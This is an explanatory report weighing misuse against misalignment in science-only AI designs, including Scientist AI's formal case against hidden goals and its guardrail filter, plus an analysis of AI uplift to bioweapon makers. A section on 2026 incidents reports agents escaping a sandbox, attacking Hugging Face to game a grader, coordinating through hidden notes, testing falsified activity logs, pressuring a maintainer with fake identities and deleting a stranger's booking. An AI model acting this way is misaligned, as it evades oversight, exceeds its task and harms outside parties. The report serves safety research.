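# Misuse or misalignment: which risk decides the safety of science-only AI

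## What science-only AI is and what it means for a risk to bind

Science-only AI is AI that its developers restrict to scientific work by limiting its knowledge or tasks, or by not giving it goals. Since the late 2010s, several AI safety researchers have proposed such systems as a safer way to get the benefits of very capable AI, such as new drugs, new materials and mathematical proofs. They worry that general-purpose AI agents, which plan and act across most of the tasks people do, might pursue aims that nobody gave them and resist correction. A system confined to science would lack some of what it needs to do that, but it might still have enough knowledge of chemistry or biology to help a person make a weapon. The dispute is about how much weight that objection deserves.

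One example of science-only AI is a program that takes a chemical structure and returns very accurate estimates of how stable the compound is, which proteins it binds to and how toxic it would be. The program has no goals, keeps no memory from one question to the next and cannot send an email or place an order. A pharmacologist who sees a high toxicity score drops the compound from a list of candidate drugs, while someone who wants to poison people keeps it for the same reason. The program computes the same score for both because the user's purpose is not among its inputs.

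Two kinds of harm come apart here. *Misuse* is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. The molecule predictor carries next to no risk of misalignment, since it pursues nothing, while its potential for misuse grows with its accuracy. (A chemist who misreads a prediction and ruins an experiment has had an accident, which is neither.)

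The toxicity score is *dual-use knowledge*, technical knowledge that is useful for both beneficial work and weapons. A system can contain a lot of this knowledge and add little danger, so people who study misuse try to measure *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the other means available to them. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Uplift also varies with the person. A patient explanation may help a beginner with a problem that an expert wouldn't notice, while a table of raw predictions may help the expert but mean nothing to the beginner.

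### Three proposals that differ in what they restrict

"Science-only AI" refers to at least three separate proposals, each restricting something different, though people often speak of them as one idea.

*STEM AI* restricts what a model knows. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) described training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would then use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the computation inside a trained model, to check that the model is not reasoning about anything else. The aim is to keep the model from learning about people, because a system without a detailed picture of human psychology is much less able to trick anyone.

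Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was surveying the field and did not advocate the idea. He thought the economic case could be strong, since solving purely technical problems such as protein folding might bring enormous benefits. He also found a weakness that none of the other ten proposals shares. Researchers could not use a STEM AI to help align later systems, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people.

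He pointed to *Thoughts on Human Models* for the case against human models. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, published it in 2019. They use "human model" to mean a part of an AI system that predicts or imitates human thinking, such as a classifier that predicts whether people would approve of an outcome.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that a system is harder to audit if it contains a model of human judgement, because the audit is then less independent of the system. Suppose a city wants a very capable system to design its mass transit, and engineers first test the system on invented cities. The designs look good. If the system has no model of human judgement, this is decent evidence that the designs are good, since the system had only its knowledge of transit to draw on. If it has one, some of its effort may have gone into what people approve of,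 so a design can look good without being good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past exams, whose scores rise but become a worse measure of how well the student understands the subject.

Kumar and Garrabrant add that software bugs do worse damage in a system that contains human models. If a programming error flipped the sign of the system's objective, a system meant to solve puzzles would do less harm than one meant to pursue what people value. A system with accurate models of people is also closer to being able to manipulate them. And if a system encodes human values and acts to satisfy them, outsiders can make threats against those values. Two other worries in the essay are speculative. A detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict goal-directed people might come to contain goal-directed parts. They think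 that human models make the second problem only slightly more likely.

In the essay, Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models has drawbacks. A system learns what people want done largely by modelling them, so without such models somebody would have to translate every useful task into terms that leave people out. Even then, some information about people would get in. A transit network exists for passengers, and even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever designed them. This looks hard to prevent in a model trained on scientific papers, which are all written by people for other people. Kumar and Garrabrant say they do not intend their arguments to be decisive; they wanted more research on an approach the field had neglected.

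*Scientist AI* restricts agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) break agency into three ingredients: intelligence, which includes knowledge and the ability to reason with it; affordances, the range of actions open to a system; and goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others. They claim that an AI system poses the dangers they fear only if it has all three, so removing any one would deal with most ways of losing control.

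Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent without having goals. It has two components: a world model, which proposes cause-and-effect theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, which takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer. The system can only output probabilities, and its developers hope to keep goals from forming by never rewarding it during training for effects on the real world. Its knowledge is broad, and Bengio and colleagues want it to be able to explain human behaviour, including deception, much as a psychologist would, without imitating it. They also foresee narrow versions for laboratory use, distilled from a general Scientist AI. These would know only the relevant sciences, which would make them much like STEM AI.

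*AI services* are AI systems restricted to particular tasks. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) collects documents that K. Eric Drexler, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, circulated among AI safety researchers between 2016 and 2018. Drexler expected many bounded systems, while much of that community pictured advanced AI as a single agent with a single set of goals. In his example, a translation system might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but it would use that knowledge only to translate a text, and its task would then be over.

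Drexler therefore sees no need to withhold knowledge from a system to keep it safe. He particularly welcomes models of people, because a system that can predict human disapproval could help constrain other systems. The AI services he describes go far beyond science and include developing new services, so the list has no fixed end. A science-only version would include only the services that do research.

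### How knowledge of people bears on misuse

Scientist AI contains a model of people, and STEM AI does not. This seems to give STEM AI an advantage on misalignment, but it compares less favorably on misuse.

A STEM AI could not screen out the poisoner with the molecule predictor, because it cannot represent the idea that a user might intend harm or predict what anyone will do with an answer. Any filter has to come from outside the model, either from a second system that does model people or from staff who check who the users are. A developer who tried to build the filter into the model would have to teach it about malicious people, and would give up the ignorance of people that defines the proposal.

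Scientist AI can in principle act as its own filter. Bengio and colleagues propose that one copy of the system estimate the probability that a given question or answer would lead to serious harm, and that the answer be withheld if the estimate passes a set threshold. Making that estimate requires some understanding of what people want and do. How well the filter would work is uncertain, because a single technical question often doesn't reveal its purpose.

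The same breadth also allows other harms. Besides weapons, Bengio and colleagues list propaganda tailored to its targets and the modelling of voters to suppress an opposition. A STEM AI would be nearly useless for either. Leaving out knowledge of people therefore removes the kinds of misuse that work by persuasion, but it leaves the technical kinds possible and makes the system unable to notice them itself. If weapons are the main worry, that is a bad tradeoff unless the outside filter is good.

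The proposals differ widely in how much they discuss misuse. Hubinger judges each of his eleven proposals on four criteria, none of which covers who will use the system. Outer alignment is whether the training objective is one that people would want a system to pursue, and inner alignment is whether training really produces a system that pursues it. The other two, which concern competitiveness, are whether a team could afford to build the system and whether the finished system would do the work that people want from advanced AI.

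His discussion of STEM AI mentions no malicious user, though two of its points come close. The first concerns later misalignment. He worries about a "vulnerable world" in which the technology that STEM AI produces makes advanced AI easier to build but no more likely to be aligned. He also suggests that the benefits could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, a lead too large for rivals to overcome, and he counts this in the proposal's favour because the leader could invest in alignment. The risk of misuse would depend on who that leader is. Kumar and Garrabrant touch on the same question when they observe that giving everyone, or a few people, a superintelligent system that does not encode their values would not obviously lead to a good future.

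Drexler discusses misuse in one short passage of a very long report. He treats AI services as neutral tools that could help bad actors in expected and unimagined ways, but could also help detect and stop them. Bengio and colleagues are the most explicit about misuse. They name weapons and say of Scientist AI that "further measures are needed to prevent misuse".

### Two senses in which a risk can bind

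The *binding risk* can mean either the largest risk left once developers have built the restricted system, or the risk that settles whether to choose the restricted system in the first place. These can easily be different risks. Suppose a town replaces its lead water pipes, and afterwards bacteria are the greatest danger in the water. The water board then knows where to spend next year's money, but not whether replacing the pipes was a mistake. To judge that decision, it has to ask how much lead the old pipes were leaching, what the work cost, and whether the new pipes carry more bacteria than the old ones did.

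A little notation keeps the two apart. Let $A$ and $U$ stand for the expected harm from misalignment and from misuse under an unrestricted system, and let $A'$ and $U'$ stand for the same two quantities under a restricted one. Misuse binds in the first sense when

$$U' > A'.$$

The second sense concerns the choice between the systems, and there the differences count. Restriction is worth having when

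$$A - A' > (U' - U) + B,$$

where $B$ is whatever benefit the restriction costs. If restriction leaves misuse exactly where it was, then $U' - U$ is zero and misuse drops out of the decision altogether, even if it is by far the largest danger that remains.

How much the misuse risk of a science-only AI matters depends on the alternative. A general-purpose agent with the same grasp of chemistry and biology would carry most of the same misuse risk, so that risk does little to decide between the two. If the alternative is building nothing, all of the misuse risk has to be weighed against the scientific benefits. People who disagree about science-only AI are sometimes making different comparisons without noticing it.

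Restricting an AI to science can change the risk of misuse too. The risk could fall if developers also withhold the most dangerous parts of biology, or rise if they become so confident that the system will not turn against people that they release it more freely than they would an agent.

### The two positions

The argument for misuse as the binding risk is that restricting an AI to science addresses the danger from the system itself but not the danger from its users. The system is useful because it provides scientific knowledge, and a version without anything a weapon maker could want might not be worth building. So the better the restriction works, the larger the share of the remaining danger that comes from users. A reputation for safety will also bring the system more users.

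Drexler comes nearest to holding this view. In his preface he calls the problems of what AI systems might choose to do "relatively tractable", and says that his work implicitly highlights what humans might choose to do with such capabilities. Scott Alexander, in his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of the report, also took him to be more concerned about misuse by people than about the catastrophes of the single-agent picture. But Drexler differs only in emphasis. He still thinks that people could use AI services to build dangerous agents, with catastrophic or even existential results, and nothing in his treatment of misuse implies that bounded systems are a mistake. He therefore supports the view in the first sense of binding but does not address the second.

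The opposing case is that if developers do not build restricted systems, they will build unrestricted ones containing the same dangerous science, so misuse is no reason to prefer unrestricted systems. People who misuse technology can also be deterred, caught and stopped, whereas a misaligned system more capable than its makers might leave nobody able to correct the error.

Bengio and colleagues accept most of this. They firmly believe that loss of control could be irreversible and could extend to human extinction, but they are much less sure how likely it is. They grant that opinions vary and rely on the precautionary principle, which calls for caution before anyone runs an experiment that poses a severe danger of unknown likelihood. They do not argue that misuse will be easy to handle. The first half of the opposing case is strong whenever the alternative really is an agent. The second half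 also assumes that society can limit misuse by other means, and a single successful attack with a weapon of mass destruction would also be hard to correct.

None of these authors claims that law can supply that premise by itself. Bengio and colleagues say technical measures alone cannot deal with the misuse of a Scientist AI, and they want legislation, regulation and international treaties as well as guardrails and security. Drexler calls for studying new policy options, which suggests he did not think the existing ones were enough. Alexander reads him as more relaxed, guessing that Drexler hopes "the usual processes", or well-meaning people with their own AI services, will cope.

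## How restriction lowers the risk of misalignment

The value of restricting an AI to science depends partly on how much the restriction reduces the expected harm from misalignment, from $A$ to $A'$ in the notation above. Nobody can measure either quantity today, but researchers can identify which ingredient of a dangerous system a restriction removes and ask whether training could restore it.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues attributed the danger to the combination of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and noted that each can be reduced by degrees. Developers can narrow a system's knowledge to one field, limit the actions it can take, or keep it from planning far ahead. STEM AI uses the first method, and AI services use the other two. Scientist AI keeps its broad knowledge but has no goals and almost no affordances.

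Removing affordances is easier than removing goals, since it mostly means not connecting the system to anything. Goals are harder to remove because developers don't program them directly into a neural network. They can arise while a model learns to continue human writing, which is full of people trying to survive, persuade and get their way. They can also arise from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever behaviour scored well. A model may then learn a goal that fits the score during training but leads to behaviour its developers didn't want once they put it to use.

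### Three barriers against hidden goals

Reinforcement learning selects systems that are good at making things happen. The 2025 design therefore fixes the training objective so that it does not depend on anything the system causes. For example, if developers score a system that forecasts bank failures on whether banks later fail as forecast, it can improve its score by issuing alarming forecasts that start bank runs. It gains nothing from starting a bank run if they score it only on how well it explains a fixed set of past records.

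The design also gives the system no memory between queries. A system would need to record its progress to carry out a scheme over many conversations. Even without internal memory, it could write notes somewhere and read them later, so the design rules out external memory too.

The third barrier is the *prior*, the probability a theory has before any data come in. Scientist AI weighs many theories of the world at once, and its prior favours short ones. If a theory $T$ takes $L(T)$ bits to write down, its prior probability is proportional to $2^{-L(T)}$, so each additional bit halves it. If two theories explain the data equally well, but one contains ten extra bits of agentic instructions that serve some hidden aim, the longer theory's prior probability is lower by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

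That is a modest penalty. After the data come in, the odds between the two theories are

$$\frac{P(T_{\text{hidden}} \mid D)}{P(T_{\text{honest}} \mid D)} = \frac{1}{1024} \times \frac{P(D \mid T_{\text{hidden}})}{P(D \mid T_{\text{honest}})},$$

so the hidden-goal theory draws level if it fits the data 1,024 times better, which is very little when there are billions of records. There are also 1,024 different strings of ten bits. If each of them encoded some hidden aim, the whole family would have as much prior probability as the honest theory. The prior therefore works well against any particular hidden goal that explains nothing, but it works against hidden goals as a class only if few short additions to a theory amount to a working agenda.

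Also, a neural network only approximates the ideal calculation, so training could produce a network that schemes even if the prior ruled out every scheming theory. The later work on Scientist AI is mostly about the gap between the network and the ideal calculation.

### The 2026 safety argument

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a formal argument about one component, the Predictor, which takes a question and some context and returns a probability. Ordinary code around it, the Scaffold, controls which questions go in and which answers come out. The Scaffold also uses the Predictor as a Guardrail, a version of the self-filter described earlier. Here the threshold applies to how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm.

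The target of training is the *Bayesian posterior*, which is the prior updated on a fixed dataset:

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n).$$

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest to the extent that it approximates this posterior. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because it may have too little data or a poor prior, but it does not distort its answers for the sake of their effects.

The argument first requires *epistemically contextualized* data, in which every record is labeled as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, when the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, the dataset records only that the society made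 the claim. The Predictor has to consider the truth of the claim as one possible explanation of why anyone would make it.

The labels matter for goals as well as for accuracy. Suppose the raw text contains the sentence "I will do anything to avoid being switched off". Training makes an ordinary language model better at producing sentences like this one. The Predictor instead treats the sentence as evidence about a speaker, and training makes it better at explaining why the speaker said it. For the same reason, the design does not start from an existing language model, which would already have learned from unlabelled text, even though this gives up a large head start.

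The second requirement is *consequence-invariant training*. Developers may not reward or penalise a Predictor for what its answers would bring about, whether through the objective, the updates or the choice between saved versions. They may still train it to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If they later observe what a released answer did, they may record that only as an ordinary observation in a new dataset for a new training run. A company that kept the versions its customers liked and dropped the rest would break this rule, because it would be weakly rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

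The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. Let $\sigma$ be any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities, and let $\sigma Q$ be the Predictor $Q$ with its questions relabelled to match. A training process $\nu$ is consequence-invariant if each step is exactly as likely to turn $\sigma Q$ into $\sigma Q'$ as it is to turn $Q$ into $Q'$:

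$$\nu(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = \nu(Q \to Q').$$

An example in the paper shows why accuracy alone is not enough. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right at each tick. The Predictor publishes the probability that the next step goes right, and any published number between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual probability. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a Predictor could steer the marker without ever making a mistake. To bring the marker to 5 from both sides, it would have to favour a right step at both 3 and −3. A Predictor that is invariant under swapping left and right cannot do this, because if it favours right at 3, it must favour left at −3. It may still steer the marker towards 0, because that pattern is symmetric. Invariance protects only against steering that breaks a symmetry, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how many useful symmetries the real world has.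 They also require only the training process to be invariant, since a partly trained Predictor will make asymmetric errors anyway.

### The bound and what it leaves unproved

The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an agreed amount even when it runs behind its own Guardrail. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far they are from the honest posterior. They then define two quantities. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, when the networks are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every step $t$,

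$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The proof first considers each band separately. Within a band, the dangerous share is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times what it was at the start, and so at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. The average over the bands can't exceed this bound either. If one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training multiplies it by a billion, the theorem gives no protection. The bound depends on $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$, and neither can be computed directly in practice.

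The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one illustration, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that could severely harm a hundred initially healthy users. If harming each user takes a hundred exchanges that the Guardrail wrongly passes as safe, the Predictor has to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error had a one-in-a-hundred chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

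Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence and that the figures only give a sense of scale. The argument looks weakest to a sceptic here, because a neural network reuses the same internal computation across 10,000 similar questions, so a single flaw in how it represents emotional dependence could produce all the errors at once. Bengio and colleagues allow for something like this in an appendix. They note that the rarity can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the training loss, and they count a systematic misreading of language that happens to favour the harm as a dangerous case. They answer that such cases must themselves be rare, which is again a claim about $R_{\text{shell}}$.

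For $C_{\text{bad}}$, the argument is that training without any signal about consequences does not favor dangerous Predictors. They could become more common only by accident, if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as fit or coherence. This is plausible, but it does not prove that no such correlation exists. Bengio and colleagues propose looking for one by training many Predictors, searching for dangerous ones at matched levels of loss, and checking whether the features that guide training predict which ones are dangerous. Such tests could refute the claim but could not establish it on their own.

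The safety argument also depends on other assumptions. The paper specifies what the labelling of data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It assumes that the Guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched the honest posterior exactly, but checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. If each release may add up to 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, and these effects simply add together, a thousand releases could add 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Somebody also has to specify the harm in advance. Readers who doubt the claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$ can fall back on a simpler result, that with enough computing power the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. That result doesn't establish how much computing power is enough.

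LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, makes stronger claims than the paper it announces. It describes deception as extremely unlikely and says that safety and accuracy involve no trade-off. The paper says that $R_{\text{shell}}$ being small is a conjecture that nobody has yet established for any specific scenario. In both documents, the argument covers hidden goals inside the Predictor but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that someone builds around the Predictor.

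### Is a predictor really different from an agent?

The distinction between predictors and agents is less sharp than the names suggest, so we can infer very little about what a system will do from the fact that it can be described as a predictor. A classifier trained to grade chess moves by quality only classifies, but it becomes a chess player if it is set up to play whichever move it grades highest. Likewise, a language model only predicts the next word, yet people use language models as agents every day.

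The better defence of Scientist AI rests on how training selects outputs. A capable agent is worrying because it picks its outputs to reach a result, so if people change their plans, it changes its outputs to get the result anyway. A predictor trained only for truth gives the same answer whatever the reader intends to do about it (leaving aside forecasts that affect their own truth). Training methods also vary in how much they reward outcomes. At one extreme, a developer rewards a system for a company's share price over years of continuous action. Current language models are rewarded for shorter tasks with less contact with the world, and Scientist AI is not rewarded for outcomes. It seems reasonable to expect less agency at Scientist AI's end of the range. This is not guaranteed, and the expectation is weakest where people ask the predictor for something like a robot's control code and then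 run it unread.

Restriction could also raise the risk of misalignment indirectly. Agency is useful for getting things done, so a system trained without it may need more computing power to reach the same ability, such as finding a cure for a given cancer. If more computing power makes hidden agency more likely, some of the safety gain disappears. In an extreme case, a developer could avoid ordinary training altogether and draw random networks until one scored well, which few people would call safer. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make hidden agency less likely, because their objective has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. Which effect is larger probably depends on the ability in question, and finding out may take experiments.

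Forecasts that affect whether they come true are a separate problem. The 2025 proposal was to ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive to steer events, but the forecast then describes the wrong world, because the person asking will read the answer and act on it. The 2026 design treats releasing an answer as an intervention and has the system predict what would follow. Sometimes several answers would each come true if released, and the Scaffold must choose one by explicit rules that people can audit.

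Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that any such choice leaves discretion that a capable system could learn to bend. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will read the answer too. A forecast of 0.1 would come true, because the money would dry up, and so would a forecast of 0.9. (So would 0.8, but only precariously.) His remedy is to report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Write $f(C)$ for the chance of success once the oracle has announced the set $C$. He asks for the smallest set that satisfies

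$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\},$$

which means that the set contains exactly the outcomes that could follow if readers acted on it or on any part of it. A standard theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest one exists, so the oracle has nothing left to choose. If the startup would have a 30% chance with no forecast at all, then under a mild assumption the simplified version of the answer is the interval from 0.1 to 0.3. That leaves out 0.9, which would also have come true, and Heitzig offers a wider variant for people who find this unfair. He presents the rule as a complement to Scientist AI. It would apply in the Scaffold, since the Predictor's own target is already unique, though a Scaffold that must release a single number would still need to get from the interval to a number.

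The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a network might contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the task of extracting it *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues add an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements in plain language that bear on a question. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, which feeds into the final answer, so a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion creates an inconsistency that training penalises. This helps with knowledge that can be put into sentences, but Bengio and colleagues accept that it could miss knowledge that is never expressed in words. For that case they rely on the claim that a hidden schemer would still need many coordinated errors, a defence that depends on the estimate of how rare such errors are.

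### What leaving out knowledge of people removes

The Predictor has a great deal of knowledge about people, so its safety depends on training not producing an unwanted goal. STEM AI's design accepts some chance of such a goal but leaves out the knowledge that would make it most dangerous.

Suppose a STEM AI had such a goal. Deceiving its overseers would require some understanding that they hold beliefs and that those beliefs can be false. Manipulating them would require predicting which message would influence them. Behaving well only under observation would require working out when they are watching and what they would object to. A system that has never modelled a human mind would do all of this badly, if at all. Its test results would then be better evidence of how it behaves in general, which was the main attraction for Kumar and Garrabrant.

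The system can still have the goal, and can still pursue it in ways that don't require understanding people's minds. A system that designs bridges inside a simulator can exploit an error in the simulator's physics without knowing that engineers exist. It can also mislead people without any concept of misleading them. If human graders tend to give higher marks to designs with tidy diagrams, training will favour tidy diagrams whether or not the designs are sound. Developers also could not tell a system to avoid hurting people if it has no concept of people.

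A science-only AI might still learn about people, because scientific papers and problems reveal a lot about their authors. The transparency tools in Hubinger's version of the proposal would have to be able to detect a model of people that the developers had tried to keep out.

A single system cannot have both kinds of protection in full. Bengio and colleagues want their Guardrail to catch harms such as an AI persuading its operators to switch off monitoring, and a Predictor with no knowledge of people couldn't estimate the chance of that. A developer could still combine the two protections by using a Scientist AI to guard a narrow scientific model.

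### Agents that acted without authorisation in 2026

Until recently, the evidence for misalignment came mostly from theory and staged experiments. In 2026, several developers reported that their own agents had acted without authorisation on real systems. Lu and Bengio (2026) summarise these cases in *AI Safety*, using accounts by OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Bengio also leads the work on Scientist AI, so he has an interest in how people interpret the cases.

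The largest case began in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. In July, the company reported that agents under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later investigations by OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though each was supposed to work alone. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. The agents shared no lasting memory, so they left notes for one another in a service they could all reach. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the notes, the agents found another way to leave notes.

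The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could make their results look legitimate. They had already found a shortcut to the correct answers, but they acted on the assumption that the grader would inspect their records and reject answers obtained that way. The grader did not inspect the records. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had also tested, on a small scale, a way to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run.

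During security exercises at Anthropic, agents running on Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. The agents were partly mistaken about what was real, but one older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer model stopped at the same point. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave an agent internet access and turned off some safeguards. The agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project outside its assignment, invented online identities to support the change, and kept pressing the human maintainer after someone had identified the code as harmful.

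Lu and Bengio also describe a man in Australia who asked his AI assistant whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant removed the person at the top of the list. He told it to undo this at once, but it could not restore the booking.

These are cases of misalignment in the sense used here, at least where the agents knew or suspected that they had gone beyond their task. Nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on Hugging Face. The cases are also real examples of some older worries, since agents coordinated without permission and experimented with hiding what they did. Developers may not notice such trouble early. An OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorised communication in May but did not understand what it meant, and the broader investigation started only on 19 July.

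These cases are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The unwanted aims all grew out of an assigned task, such as passing a test or getting a gym place, and none of the accounts describes an agent that had a lasting ambition of its own or that people could not stop once they stepped in. Three of the four settings were security tests, where agents were assigned to break into systems and the safeguards were sometimes off. The cases don't show how often agents behave this way in normal use, whether a more capable system would seize power, or whether people would catch it if it tried.

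Restriction would have blocked these episodes at different points. A Predictor without network access can't attack anyone. Rewarding an agent for passing a test gives it a reason to cheat, and consequence-invariant training leaves out that reward. Keeping the system ignorant of people would have helped more in some cases than in others, because faking identities and pressuring the maintainer depended on a model of human trust, while breaking into a computer with a weak password takes almost none. Many of the failures that Lu and Bengio list were also ordinary engineering faults, such as networks that testers wrongly believed were closed and services that didn't check permissions. They therefore present Scientist AI as a supervisor for agents that people will keep using, alongside tighter permissions and independent monitoring. This evidence suggests that limiting what a system can reach is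 at least as good a way to prevent such incidents as removing its goals, and developers already know how to do much of it.

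## How much scientific AI helps a would-be weapon maker

An AI restricted to science keeps its scientific knowledge, so the expected harm from misuse ($U'$ above) depends on how much that knowledge helps someone who wants to hurt many people. Researchers can partly test this. They have given AI models laboratory problems, and they have given beginners access to the models and counted how many succeeded.

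Most research on this question is about biology. Chemical weapons harm only the people exposed to them, while some biological agents spread from person to person. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, therefore expects AI to increase the worst possible harm more in biology than in chemistry.

### The stages between intent and attack

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical attack as a series of stages. A person who intends harm chooses a biological idea, turns it into data such as a genome, turns the data into live material, grows and tests the material, and disperses it. The attack fails if any stage fails.

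Knowledge is the main obstacle early on. Much of it is public, but it is scattered across papers that non-specialists struggle to understand. Making live material also takes equipment, supplies and practical skill, and some companies that sell made-to-order DNA check what their customers order. Knowledge still matters at this stage because experiments often fail and somebody has to work out why. Growing and testing depend more on facilities and skill. Dispersal takes engineering and planning, and a group has to organise the whole effort in secret. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that researchers understand this operational side less well than the laboratory work.

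Past programmes ran into several of these obstacles. One of Aum Shinrikyo's biological projects failed even though the Japanese doomsday cult had written instructions and a lead researcher with a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink thinks the most likely explanation is that the researcher lacked *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that written protocols leave out, such as the quirks of a particular set-up or how a hand movement should feel. Iraq's state programme had the machinery for one production step but probably lacked the expertise to use it. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes also struggled to pass knowledge between large teams while working in secret. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. According to Transformer, it could have killed hundreds if the cult had worked out how to deliver the weapon.

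Let $p_i$ be the chance of getting through stage $i$, given success at the stages before it. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

Suppose the four stages have chances of success of 1/2, 1/10, 1/10 and 1/5, so that $P$ is 1 in 1,000. An AI system that raises one of the middle chances from 1/10 to 4/10 quadruples $P$, but only to 1 in 250. A sceptic will point out that $P$ is still low, while a worried observer will point out that it has quadrupled.

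The expected number of successful attacks is $N \times P$, where $N$ is the number of attempts and $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds. AI could raise $N$ too. Sandbrink argues that more people may try if a weapon merely seems within reach. He cites al-Qaeda, which began serious work on a biological weapon only after the US government commented on the risks of bioterrorism.

### A wider pool or a higher ceiling

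Sandbrink's main contribution is to separate two kinds of AI that people tend to lump together. Large language models, which learn mostly from text, can explain a technical subject, suggest why an experiment failed and perhaps eventually direct laboratory robots. They let more people do what experts can already do. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or propose molecules or sequences. They increase the worst harm that a skilled group could cause, because they might help it design something more dangerous than anything in nature.

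A design tool gives a beginner very little help. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and could not get much out of the results. A language model gives an expert some help, but in 2023 Sandbrink did not expect it to take the expert far beyond what was already possible. He thought that combining the two kinds of tool could let more people cause the greater harm that design tools make possible. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects them to merge within a few years, as biologists start sending their questions to AI agents that run the specialised tools and explain the output.

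The molecule predictor from the start of this report is very close to a design tool, and so are the narrow laboratory versions of Scientist AI. The full Scientist AI is closer to a language model. It would answer questions in plain language, so a user could list five reasons why an experiment might have failed and ask how likely each one is. Without its Guardrail, it would be an excellent troubleshooter for anyone. A complete set of AI services would include both kinds of system, so it would come closest to the combination that worried Sandbrink.

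It is less clear how much STEM AI would help a weapon maker. It would have learned from the same textbooks and papers as a language model, but teaching also requires guessing what the student has misunderstood, and a system with no model of people would be bad at that. It would probably help experts, who can ask precise questions and use terse answers, much more than beginners. If so, leaving out knowledge of people somewhat reduces the number of would-be weapon makers the system could help, but not the worst harm they could cause with it.

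Restricting agency should also remove some uplift. Sandbrink expects autonomous laboratory systems to let a few people do work that once took a large team, and a small team is easier to hide. The user of a system that only answers questions still has to place the orders, run the experiments and manage the helpers. So $U'$ is probably somewhat smaller than $U$ for the same level of scientific knowledge.

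### What narrow design tools have done

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI tool for discovering drugs could also propose toxic chemicals. It produced about 40,000 candidate molecules in six hours, but the researchers did not make any of them.

Like the molecule predictor, the tool had no goals, so misuse was the largest risk left. The demonstration is much weaker evidence of how large that risk was. The candidates were predictions, and nobody could know how many were as toxic as predicted, or how many a chemist could make at all, without making them. People who want to poison others can also choose from known poisons, so few of them need a long list of new ones. Such a list would matter more to a skilled group that wanted something unfamiliar.

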